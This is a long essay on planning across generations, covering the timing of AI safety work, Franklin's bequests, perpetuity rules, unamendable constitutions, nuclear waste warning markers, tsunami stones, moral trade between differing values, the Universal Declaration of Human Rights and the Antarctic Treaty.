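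Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that a danger may arrive before later generations can work on it. Many people will have a chance to work on a threat that arrives in fifty years, but only those working now can prepare for one that arrives in ten. Work on a problem also tends to have diminishing returns. If each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, one more hour is worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth of the work.

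Cotton-Barratt applied this to advanced AI, comparing its arrival within twenty years with its arrival in the fifty years after that. He collected rough estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median view was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates an hour spent preparing for early arrival was worth about three times as much as an hour spent preparing for late arrival.

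A second model assumed that work attracts more work, so an early boost keeps growing until the solution is needed. In this model, the value of an hour's work depends on how much work the problem has already received, not on the total it will receive later, because the same hour is a larger boost to a problem that has received less. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work so far. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66, so preparing for late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much as preparing for early arrival.

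These numbers are very uncertain. Estimates of how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. But the models show how much the answer depends on timing. With the other medians unchanged, preparing for early arrival is better under the first model if early arrival is more than about 7 percent as likely as late arrival, and under the second if it is more than a third as likely. If early arrival is at least half as likely as late arrival, preparing for it is therefore better under both models.

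Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would also neglect early scenarios because few want to risk a career on them. If the danger doesn't come early, twenty years spent preparing for it will probably look like a waste. A group can bear this risk more easily than one person. Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* also argues that nobody can know when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their work together as a portfolio that allows for this uncertainty.

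Such planning is simplest with one planner. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a model published on LessWrong, finds the best schedule for a single funder who controls all the money and divides it between research and gaining influence. Real funders have to rely on other people, including successors they will never meet. Money, trained people and political influence are good things to leave to successors, who can use them against whichever danger turns out to matter most, but successors can also use them for something unrelated to those dangers.

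## Arrangements meant to bind or warn people centuries ahead

Benjamin Franklin left money to two cities under conditions that ran for 200 years. In a codicil to his will, added in June 1789, ten months before he died, he left £1,000 each to Boston, his birthplace, and Philadelphia, his adopted home.

### Franklin's two funds

Each city had to lend the money to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship there. A borrower could take between £15 and £60 at 5 percent interest, had to find two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan, and repaid a tenth of it each year. The managers would then lend the repayments and interest to other craftsmen.

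Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, from Boston's city archives, quotes Franklin's plan for £1,000 to grow at 5 percent to about £131,000 in a century. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend the other £31,000 for a second century, growing it to £4,061,000. The people of Boston would get £1,061,000 of that and the state government £3 million, to use as they liked.

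By 1990, Franklin's funds held far less than he had forecast. Yenawine's *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995) gives their combined value in 1991 as $6.5 million, compared with his forecast of $36 million. Woltman's *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (1990) reported about $4.5 million in Boston and $520,000 in Philadelphia, while Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?* puts the Pennsylvania total at $2 million. The $520,000 and $2 million figures agree if Woltman counted only the city's share, since Franklin gave the city about 26 percent and the state the rest.

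A slightly lower return makes a large difference over a century. At 4 percent instead of 5, £1,000 grows to only about £50,500. In 1894 Boston's managers paid the city $329,300 for public works, which implies a total of about $431,000 if they kept to Franklin's proportions. Appalachian State University's *Ben's Life and Will* puts his forecast for the end of the first century at about $582,000. The part Boston kept invested then grew at roughly 4 percent a year until 1990.

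Yenawine found that managers in Boston and Philadelphia failed to keep the money on loan to craftsmen. Franklin had assumed that young men would keep finishing apprenticeships and opening shops, but factories replaced many of those shops in the nineteenth century, and few applicants met his conditions. Boston's managers left much of the idle money with an insurance company. Philadelphia's managers lent more of their money but often failed to collect it.

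Some of the offices Franklin relied on also disappeared. He had put Boston's fund under the town's selectmen and three church ministers, but when Boston became a city in 1822, aldermen replaced the selectmen. According to Swett, the state's highest court ruled in 1903 that the aldermen had no authority over the fund, and it appointed new managers the next year. The money paid for a trade school, which opened in 1908.

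The loans largely failed, but the money lasted two centuries and paid for education. It lasted because the courts were willing to replace the managers while keeping Franklin's general purpose. Neither city went through conquest or revolution in that time, so the bequests are weak evidence of how a trust would fare in a country that did.

### Why the law limits the dead

Franklin's funds could run for so long because they were charitable. English and American courts developed the rule against perpetuities to limit private gifts. In its traditional form, the rule voids a future gift unless it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the giver made it. A landowner could leave a farm to a grandchild not yet born, but not to whichever descendant is alive in 2300.

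Judges had practical reasons for this. Heirs who can't sell or divide land may be unable to put it to better use, and a dead owner can't change terms that have become harmful. Compound interest is another concern, since £1,000 at 5 percent would grow to £39 trillion in 500 years. In 1797 the London merchant Peter Thellusson left most of a fortune of about £600,000 to accumulate until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. Alarmed, Parliament restricted such accumulations in 1800. But legal costs and poor management had consumed most of the fortune's growth by the time Thellusson's heirs divided it in 1859.

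The law lets charities continue indefinitely because they serve the public, and courts can redirect a charity whose original purpose has become impossible. Since the 1980s, many American states have weakened or abolished the rule against perpetuities for private trusts, partly to attract trust business.

### Clauses nobody may amend

Constitutions can bind later generations. Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, forbids amendments that would abolish the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters remembered March 1933, when the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws, even unconstitutional ones. The Nazis had arrested Communist deputies and intimidated others, but they also obtained the two-thirds majority that the old constitution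 required for an amendment.

Germany's Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaks Article 79(3), though it has never done so. In 2009 it relied on the clause to limit how much power German governments may hand to the European Union. The German people can still escape the clause by freely adopting a new constitution under Article 146. The clause has lasted 77 years, but no German government in that time has tried to end democracy, so it hasn't yet been tested against the danger its drafters had in mind.

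An unamendable clause protects whatever its drafters value. In March 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery in the states. Only a few states had ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. The original constitution had also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves, but only until 1808, and Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day allowed.

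Most constitutions don't last long enough to bind distant generations. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated in 2009 that half end within about 19 years. If the yearly risk of ending stayed constant, only about one in 1,500 would survive for two centuries. The American and Norwegian constitutions have both lasted that long, which suggests that the risk falls once a constitution is established. The study also found that constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, since politicians could adapt them instead of replacing them.

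Madeleine Daepp and colleagues reported in 2015 that half of publicly traded American companies disappeared from the market within about ten years, often through mergers, and that older companies were no safer than younger ones. Universities have a better reputation for endurance. The educator Clark Kerr counted about 85 Western institutions founded by 1520 that still existed in recognisable form, about 70 of them universities. But his count leaves out the institutions that failed, so we can't use it to estimate the odds of survival.

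### Offices for people not yet born

Some governments have created offices to represent later generations, who can't vote or return a favour. The Well-being of Future Generations Act, which Wales passed in 2015, sets seven goals, including a healthier and a more equal Wales, and requires public bodies to take account of long-term effects. The goals drew on a national consultation, according to *A practical guide to long-term planning* (weeatquince, 2021), a post by a pseudonymous adviser to government officials. A commissioner can review how public bodies behave and recommend changes, but can't overrule them.

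In the best-known example of the Act's influence, Mark Drakeford, the first minister of Wales, rejected a relief motorway near Newport in 2019. It would have cost about £1.6 billion, and a planning inspector had recommended it. The commissioner had opposed the road, but Drakeford gave its cost and environmental damage as his reasons, and he might have rejected it without the Act. The government later cancelled or scaled back many other road schemes. Courts have given the Act little force. In 2019, a judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure because she considered its duties too general. By 2026 the Act had changed how Welsh public bodies justify their decisions, and probably some of the decisions, but people still couldn't rely on it to stop a decision that affected them.

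UN member states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. They promised to consider later generations in their decisions and to review progress at a meeting in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. No court can enforce these promises. By 2026 the declaration had given campaigners an agreed text to quote and a date for the review, but governments still had every option they had before.

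A stronger office for future generations may not survive, because one that can delay legislation annoys the legislators who can close it. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let its head demand time to comment on bills. Legislators didn't fill the post after the first five-year term, and formally abolished it in 2010. Hungary appointed a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then made the post part of a larger office in 2012.

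### Warnings for ten thousand years

Nuclear waste remains dangerous for far longer than any constitution has lasted. In the early 1980s the US Department of Energy convened the Human Interference Task Force to work out how to keep people from digging into buried waste by accident. Its report, *Reducing the likelihood of future human activities*, concludes that permanent markers and widely distributed records could make such accidents much less likely for perhaps thousands of years. The task force also proposed a universal symbol for buried hazardous waste. Thousands of ordinary waste sites could use the same symbol, so people would have a reason to keep learning it.

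Thomas Sebeok, an expert on signs and language who advised the project, doubted that one message could remain understandable for 10,000 years. He proposed writing for about three generations ahead and asking readers to renew the message for the next three. He also suggested an "atomic priesthood" that would use ritual and legend to keep people away. If each renewal covers 75 years, 10,000 years requires about 133 of them. Even if each had a 99 percent chance of success, the chance that all would succeed is only about 26 percent. The warning could still survive a missed renewal if the old message stayed readable long enough for a later generation to find it.

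The department later built a repository for waste from nuclear weapons production in a salt bed in New Mexico, about 650 metres underground. Government rules covered the next 10,000 years and required the most permanent markers practicable. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) reports how four teams of experts imagined who might live near the site. The teams considered that people might drill for minerals or water, or dig a deep tunnel between cities that could run into the waste. One team expected drilling for resources to stop within 300 years, because people would have used up the oil or found other energy.

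*Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) then asked two further teams to design the markers. Both teams wanted large earth banks, stone monoliths inscribed in several languages, and chambers holding more detailed information. They chose cheap materials not worth stealing, and added a star map so that readers could work out how long ago the site had closed. Team A wanted a forbidding place with no obvious centre, nothing to suggest treasure, and pictures of faces showing horror and sickness. Team B preferred a plain layout that drew visitors to the centre to read about the waste.

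The teams estimated how likely the markers were to survive, and how likely people were to understand them if they did. Multiplying Team B's estimates gives the chance that markers would still be there and that a crew exploring for minerals would understand them:

| Society's technology | After 500 years | After 2,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced than today's | 81% | 77% | 84% |
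| Similar to today's | 81% | 68% | 48% |
| Less advanced than today's | 72% | 49% | 12% |

The last figure in the top row is so high because Team B was almost certain that an advanced society 10,000 years from now could read a surviving marker. Team A members' estimates of the chance that a mineral crew would understand a surviving marker ranged from 20 to 95 percent, assuming a society like today's at that date.

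Neither team estimated whether a crew that understood the warning would stop. Team A considered its job done once people understood, since any digging after that would be deliberate. Team B said no message could guarantee that people would obey. *Effectiveness of Passive Institutional Controls in Reducing Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Guzowski and colleagues, 1996) provided estimates for the site's safety assessment, but in 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency refused to let the department count markers and records as reducing the risk of drilling. The refusal was reasonable given how little evidence there was.

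From 2011 to 2018, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran a project on preserving records, knowledge and memory of nuclear waste sites. Its participants concluded that no single method would be reliable enough, and recommended combining archives and markers with museums, local traditions and regular reviews. They also designed a short Key Information File, which ordinary readers could understand and many institutions could store, and a fuller Set of Essential Records for specialists. People near a site may still know what is there if an archive burns, and copies elsewhere may survive if those people leave. This is better than relying on one monument, though a long collapse of civilisation could destroy most of these safeguards together.

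### Whether to mark the site at all

In October 2026 Finland granted the first operating licence for a permanent repository for spent reactor fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The company Posiva may bury up to 6,500 tonnes in Onkalo, a network of tunnels more than 400 metres deep. It expects to continue until the 2120s, then fill in the tunnels and hand responsibility to the state. In August it hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026), but it now gives no start date. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, must first inspect the facility.

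STUK's review was already years behind schedule. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explains that Posiva had changed the type of clay meant to help contain the waste, and still had to show how the new clay would affect safety over at least tens of thousands of years. ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) reports Posiva's claim that the sealed canisters and a few metres of rock will contain the radiation for at least 100,000 years.

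Posiva must keep records of its nuclear waste repository for the state, but the repository is designed to stay safe even if everyone forgets it. The rock there contains no known valuable minerals, so future people would have little reason to drill into it. They would not go looking for a repository nobody remembered, but a monument might prompt them to dig. Robbers emptied most royal tombs in Egypt, and a warning that the ground holds something terrible could sound like a trick to protect something valuable.

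The New Mexico site is different because companies drill for oil and gas and mine potash nearby, so somebody could reach the waste while looking for something else. People may also pass on a rumour of buried material but forget why it is dangerous. If waste did leak, people who knew its source would have a better chance of protecting themselves. The 1993 teams considered it a moral duty to mark the site.

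Much of this dispute depends on the site. Suppose an unmarked site has a 20 percent chance of being drilled by accident over some long period, and markers would halve that chance. The markers are worth having unless they create more than a 10 percent chance that curious people will dig on purpose. If the unmarked risk is only 0.2 percent, the same markers lower it by 0.1 percentage points, and even a small chance of attracting treasure hunters would outweigh the benefit. By this reasoning, New Mexico should probably have markers and Onkalo may be better without them, though Finns can decide that in the 2120s with another century of evidence.

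### What people did with the tsunami stones

The north-eastern coast of Japan has several hundred stones commemorating tsunamis, many of them with warnings. One in the hamlet of Aneyoshi forbids building homes below it. The tsunami of 1896 left two survivors there, and the people who resettled the hamlet lived near the water again. After the tsunami of 1933 left four survivors, residents moved uphill and put up the stone. In March 2011 the water rose nearly 40 metres above sea level and stopped about 100 metres short of the stone. Every house in the hamlet survived, although the tsunami killed a mother and her three children from Aneyoshi who were elsewhere.

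Yoshihama, a larger village on the same coast, moved most of its homes uphill after the 1896 and 1933 tsunamis and used the low ground for rice fields. It lost one resident in the 2011 tsunami.

In other villages, people gradually moved back to the shore. The geographer Yaichirō Yamaguchi, who studied the coast after 1933, found that fishermen wanted to live near their boats and that higher ground often lacked water. Newcomers who had never seen a great tsunami also settled on the empty land. Tarō had lost more than 2,700 people in the two earlier disasters, but its residents rebuilt on low ground and relied on sea walls about ten metres high. The 2011 tsunami went over the walls and killed more than 150 people there.

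People can therefore understand a warning and still ignore it, a possibility the 1993 estimates left out. Aneyoshi is weak evidence that stones work by themselves, because the survivors had already decided to move and only 78 years passed before the next great wave. Yoshihama had also put its low ground to another use, so each generation didn't have to make the same sacrifice again. Regular practice helped in the city of Kamaishi, where schools had trained pupils to run uphill after a strong earthquake without waiting for others. All but five of nearly 3,000 pupils survived in 2011.

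People near a nuclear repository won't be reminded of the danger every few decades, as people on tsunami coasts are. But staying away from a few square kilometres of remote land is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a house beside the harbour. The tsunami stones suggest that a warning may work for a long time when it is easy to obey, but we can't infer from them whether anyone will understand a warning after 10,000 years.

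### How hard a rule should be to change

When successors can't change a rule they dislike, they can evade it or replace the whole arrangement. Franklin's managers left money unlent when his conditions no longer suited the economy, and his rules for borrowers became hard to maintain, according to My Modern Met. Countries with rigid constitutions tend to replace them sooner. But a rule that any majority can repeal fails as soon as a majority wants what it forbids.

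Sweden deals with this partly through delay. Parliament can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with an election in between. Suppose parliaments last four years, and each has a 20 percent chance of wanting to repeal a good rule for some passing advantage. If the rule has become harmful, that chance is 90 percent. When repeal requires several parliaments in a row to agree, the rule lasts this long on average:

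| Parliaments that must agree in a row | A good rule | A harmful rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 years | 4 years |
| Two | 120 years | 9 years |
| Three | 620 years | 15 years |

Requiring a second parliament's approval keeps the good rule in force a century longer and the harmful one about five years longer. But the table assumes that each parliament decides independently. If the temptation to repeal the good rule lasted through several elections, parliaments would repeal it much sooner. In an emergency, five years may also be too long to wait to remove the harmful rule.

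Planners can also fix the goal and leave the means open. Weeatquince reports that governments and businesses rarely set targets more than about 30 years ahead, but adaptive plans, which include procedures for changing course, sometimes reach further. Thames Estuary 2100, a British plan to manage tidal flooding until the end of the century, keeps several options open and adjusts to changes in the risk. The ozone treaty took the same approach by scheduling expert reviews. But successors decide what counts as a change of means, so a generation that wants to abandon the goal can claim to be pursuing it in a new way.

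Posiva must submit an updated long-term safety case for the Onkalo repository within ten years of the licence, and further reviews will follow while the repository operates. After the 2120s, anyone who finds a design mistake will have to dig through the filled tunnels to correct it.

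## Agreement between people who value different things

The engineers who designed Onkalo could assume that people centuries from now will still want to avoid radiation. Governments and movements that exist at the same time often have less in common. One may want to preserve a wilderness and another to farm it, even when both have the facts right. They can still cooperate by exchanging favours, or by agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why.

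### Trading across moral views

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes an exchange between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul eats meat, but he gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that he will stop eating meat as long as she gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but his small sacrifice brings several hundred dollars a year to a cause he cares about. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ.

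The gain is easier to measure if we suppose that two charities each have €10 million a year. The wildlife charity works in a crowded city, where €1 million would protect 1 square kilometre of habitat or treat 2,000 patients. The health charity works in a remote forest, where €1 million would protect 2 square kilometres or treat 1,000 patients. The wildlife charity values protecting a square kilometre at 3 points and treating a thousand patients at 1 point. For the health charity, these values are reversed.

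Acting alone, the wildlife charity gets 3 points per million from habitat and 2 from patients, so it spends everything on habitat. The health charity likewise spends everything on patients. If each does the other's preferred work instead, each gets twice as much of what it values.

| | Habitat protected | Patients treated | Value to wildlife charity | Value to health charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
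| Each acts alone | 10 km² | 10,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Both keep the deal | 20 km² | 20,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Only the health charity keeps it | 30 km² | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Only the wildlife charity keeps it | 0 km² | 30,000 | 30 | 90 |

This is a mild prisoner's dilemma, because a side gains 10 points a year by cheating but loses 40 a year if the deal ends. The deal could survive a lag of about 31 years between a breach and the response, using the rule for arms treaties and a discount factor of 0.95. The limit was 13.5 years with the standard payoffs.

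People on opposite sides of an issue can also trade. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each would then value the two original gifts together as much as a single $500 gift to their own side, so they should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

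*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies the idea to a fight for total control. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning everything, which it values at 100, so fighting is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. If the welfarists remove only the 60 percent of suffering animals that the ecologists would miss least, each side might get 60 for certain.

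That compromise depends on each side caring most about its first few wishes and less about the rest. It fails if one side has increasing returns. If that side values half the universe's resources only a quarter as much as all of them, it will prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half.

The two sides also have to decide who gains more, but a point on one side's scale can't be compared with a point on the other's. Tomasik expects the division to follow power, meaning each side's chance of winning a fight. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) suggests another measure, using the example of two Roman consuls who must agree on a policy. The consuls consider how likely each is to be worse off if they leave the choice to a random default. They can compare those probabilities even though they can't compare how strongly each feels.

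### Trust, pretence and threats

Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, so Ord suggests that traders could show each other receipts, or put down a deposit that they lose if they break the deal. Short trades need fewer such safeguards. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, thousands of voters used websites to find partners in other states. A supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader, while a Nader supporter in a closely contested state voted for Gore. Each had to trust the other only until election day, although neither could check the other's ballot.

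Ord considers it harder to know whether the other party would have done the same thing without a deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, and he might not know it himself. If the health charity was going to protect the forest anyway, the wildlife charity would do better to refuse the trade, spend its own money on habitat and get 90 points. But the gains from trade in the example above are large enough that the wildlife charity still does better by trading, unless it thinks there is more than an 80 percent chance that the health charity would protect the forest without a deal.

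A gift to a compromise charity can also indirectly help causes the giver dislikes. *Counterfactual Trust*, a post on Jeff Kaufman's website, points out that a charity can use only so much money, so a gift to one that both sides support may free other donors to spend more on those causes.

Traders also have a reason to misrepresent their views. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) models a Democrat and a Republican who could each redirect a $100 party donation to public parks. Each values a dollar's advantage for their own party at *g* and a dollar for parks at *a*. Without a deal, the donations cancel out and neither gains anything. If both keep the deal, each gets 200*a*. If only one keeps it, the one who cheats gets 100*g* + 100*a*, which is more than 200*a* whenever *g* is larger than *a*. Strong partisans thus gain as much from an honest deal as moderates do, but they have more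 reason to break it. Pelc adds that people may exaggerate their commitment to their cause so that the partner thinks they are giving up more.

Pelc put deals of this kind to about 4,300 Americans in two surveys in 2024. In the first, 86 percent accepted a deal over party donations and 73 percent accepted one over abortion. The most common specific worry in that survey, chosen by about a quarter of respondents, was that the partner wouldn't keep the deal. In the second, just before the presidential election, 83 percent accepted a deal over party donations (78 percent of strong partisans and 88 percent of moderates). The money was imaginary, so these figures probably overstate how many people would really trade. *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, an abstract of another version of Pelc's paper, says that trading may make people more tolerant of opponents, but the effect in the 2025 draft wasn't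 statistically significant.

Some people object to the bargaining itself. Respondents became less willing to make a deal after Pelc told them that members of Congress trade votes. Tomasik notes that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them refuse more firmly, although they may give up one sacred thing in return for another.

The prospect of payment can also encourage people to do harm. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He replies that if such offers made things worse, people would stop making them. That works for offers but not for threats, which can be made even when nobody has offered to pay. Suppose a landowner with no other reason to clear a forest threatens to do so unless a wildlife charity pays him. If the charity pays, it is better off than if he clears the forest, but worse off than if he had never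 learned what it cares about. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a post by the research organisation Forethought, warns that if groups carry out such threats, the future could end up worse than nothing. Parties would therefore need to rule out threats before revealing what they value most.

### Agreeing on conduct but not on reasons

Exchange requires each side to have something the other wants. But people often favour the same action for different reasons, and then neither side has to offer the other anything. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. Judges may agree on who should win a case while holding different theories of law. People may want to protect an endangered species because God made it, because it could yield a medicine, or because they think it has a right to exist. They can agree on a law to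 protect it without settling which reason is right, and nobody has to give up a deeply held belief. But an agreement without a shared reason gives little guidance when a new case comes up.

Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people agree on a principle but disagree about how it applies. People drafting a constitution may all support free speech but disagree about whether it covers a particular insult.

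The philosopher John Rawls wanted an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own beliefs. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while it suits both sides. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century often tolerated each other because neither could win, and either might have ended the truce once it was strong enough. An overlapping consensus should survive such a change in power, because the stronger side would still think the arrangement right.

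Ord uses "modus vivendi" for an alliance between a utilitarian and a Hindu who both promote vegetarianism. The term seems too pessimistic by Rawls's test, since neither would start promoting meat if the other became weak. But they have no shared principles to apply when they disagree about something else.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

In 1947, while a UN commission was drafting a declaration of human rights, UNESCO asked scholars and public figures what could justify such rights. Mohandas Gandhi, the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce and the Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-shu were among those who replied. A UNESCO committee concluded that people with very different philosophies could accept much the same list of rights.

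The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote the introduction to the replies UNESCO published. He recalled a meeting where someone expressed surprise that fierce ideological opponents had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought people could reach practical agreement this way, but expected the dispute to return when they had to decide how to rank and limit the rights.

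His story makes the inquiry sound more important than it was. The drafting commission declined to circulate UNESCO's report to UN members. The anthropologist Mark Goodale later found that most of the replies came from Western Europe and North America, so they were poor evidence of worldwide agreement.

The drafting is better evidence. Brazil wanted Article 1 to say that human beings are made in the image of God. The Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, objected that a declaration for the whole world shouldn't take a position on this. Brazil withdrew its proposal, and the delegates removed a phrase saying that people are endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. Both religious and secular delegates could then vote for the article, which says that people have reason and conscience but not where these come from.

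The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Among the countries that abstained, Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion, South Africa was building apartheid, and the Soviet Union and its allies wanted more emphasis on the state. Leaving out the reasons for the rights therefore didn't produce agreement where governments disagreed about the conduct itself.

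The declaration also wasn't legally binding, so governments could support it while giving up little. Britain and France voted for it while ruling colonies, as did the United States while many of its states enforced racial segregation. The list wasn't turned into binding treaties until 1966, with one mainly for civil and political rights and the other for economic, social and cultural rights. Both took effect in 1976. The declaration gave later campaigners a standard that governments had publicly accepted, but the 1948 vote mainly showed that people could agree on a statement, and it is weaker evidence that they would make sacrifices for it.

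### The Antarctic Treaty

The countries active in Antarctica had to agree much more precisely on how to behave there. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own.

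Scientists from twelve countries worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, after their governments had informally agreed that the research wouldn't affect any territorial claim. The same twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military activity, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste, and it lets the parties' observers inspect any station at any time.

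Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty provides that joining the treaty neither weakens nor strengthens a territorial claim. Nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Argentina can therefore maintain that a British station stands on Argentine land, and Britain that the land is British, while both obey the treaty. Before the treaty, a country that ignored a rival's new hut risked seeming to accept the rival's ownership. Under the treaty, the hut has no legal effect on ownership, so rivals have less reason to respond.

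The Antarctic Treaty has survived serious disputes among its members. Argentina and Britain fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but both remained members. In 1988 the members agreed on rules that could have allowed mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify them. The members then banned mining in a protocol signed in 1991. By 2025 the treaty had 58 parties, 29 of them with a vote.

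Countries with claims in Antarctica still behave as though the treaty might end. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base so that her son could be born there in 1978. Britain named part of its claim Queen Elizabeth Land in 2012, and Argentina protested. The treaty looks more like a modus vivendi than an overlapping consensus, though many countries have also come to value the continent as a place for science.

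The treaty is now under strain from interest in resources and from its voting rule. In 2024 British members of parliament heard concerns that Russian surveys near the Weddell Sea were a search for oil and gas. Russia says the surveys are scientific, which the mining ban allows. An inspector can't easily tell the difference, because the same seismic survey serves both purposes. From 2048 any voting member can ask for a conference to review the ban, but the ban doesn't expire that year, contrary to a common belief.

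Decisions require consensus. If each voting member independently has a 2 percent chance of blocking a good proposal, 22 percent of such proposals fail with the original 12 members and 44 percent fail with 29. The related body that manages fishing also requires consensus, and China and Russia have repeatedly blocked new marine reserves. In 2024 its members failed to renew a rule that spread the krill catch over a wider area. The next year, boats reached the overall catch limit so quickly that the fishery closed months early.

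The Antarctic Treaty is good evidence that rivals can set aside a question of principle for more than sixty years if they agree on specific conduct and can check it. It is weaker evidence that they would keep such an agreement when they could gain a lot by breaking it. Nobody has yet found a way to mine Antarctic minerals at a profit, so countries that obeyed the treaty gave up little they could have used. Cold War rivals also gave up little by cooperating against smallpox.

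### Is survival common ground?

Preventing human extinction looks like an ideal goal for people to agree on for different reasons. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that the case for it doesn't depend on wanting as many happy people as possible. People may also feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. And if we are unsure what is valuable, we have reason to keep humanity alive and able to find out, since extinction would leave no options.

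People who agree that extinction is bad can still disagree about how bad it is. In 2019 Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought that going from 80 percent dead to everyone dead was a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead. About three-quarters did when told to assume that humanity would have a far better future if it survived. So most people don't start with Bostrom's priorities, though many come closer to them if they expect the future to be good.

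People who give special weight to preventing suffering may doubt that humanity's survival would be good. If humanity spreads through space, it could take wild animals with it or create digital minds, and far more beings could suffer than do now. Suppose a future contains 99 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone who weighs the two equally would think it very good, but someone who gives suffering more than 99 times the weight would prefer an empty universe. Both may know all the facts, so better information wouldn't end the dispute.

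People who value different things can still agree about a great deal. Nuclear war, for example, would cause enormous suffering, and the societies that emerged from it might be crueller than ours, so people who focus on reducing suffering also have reason to prevent it. Tomasik has strong reservations about settling space, but he is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it so much, and he hopes that they will maintain safeguards against suffering in return. This moral trade would face the same commitment problem as rising powers do, because he would give his support now and the settlers would provide the safeguards later, when they might no longer need him.

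Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the field's own definitions favour one side. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as a loss of humanity's potential. By that definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years, without major technical progress, would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They also point out that most philosophers aren't utilitarians, since fewer than a quarter in one survey chose even consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism.

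Cremer and Kemp are right that a goal containing contested values can't serve as neutral ground, though they accept that a view's unpopularity doesn't show it is wrong. They propose studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are best. That would suit diplomacy too. A treaty against engineered pandemics doesn't have to mention humanity's potential, so people who would hate to see their descendants leave Earth could support it.

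Cremer and Kemp note that different moral theories may all oppose extinction without supporting the same policies. Someone who gives overwhelming weight to future generations might accept sacrifices or restrictions on freedom that someone concerned mainly with people alive today would reject. People with different values are therefore more likely to agree on precautions that require little sacrifice than on drastic ones.

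### Converging values or better bargaining

If people's values became more alike, there would be less to bargain over. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers whether this might happen, and whether better technology for making and keeping agreements could make it unnecessary. He worries that competition may push the world in a direction almost nobody would choose. Farming spread partly this way. Early farmers were often sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

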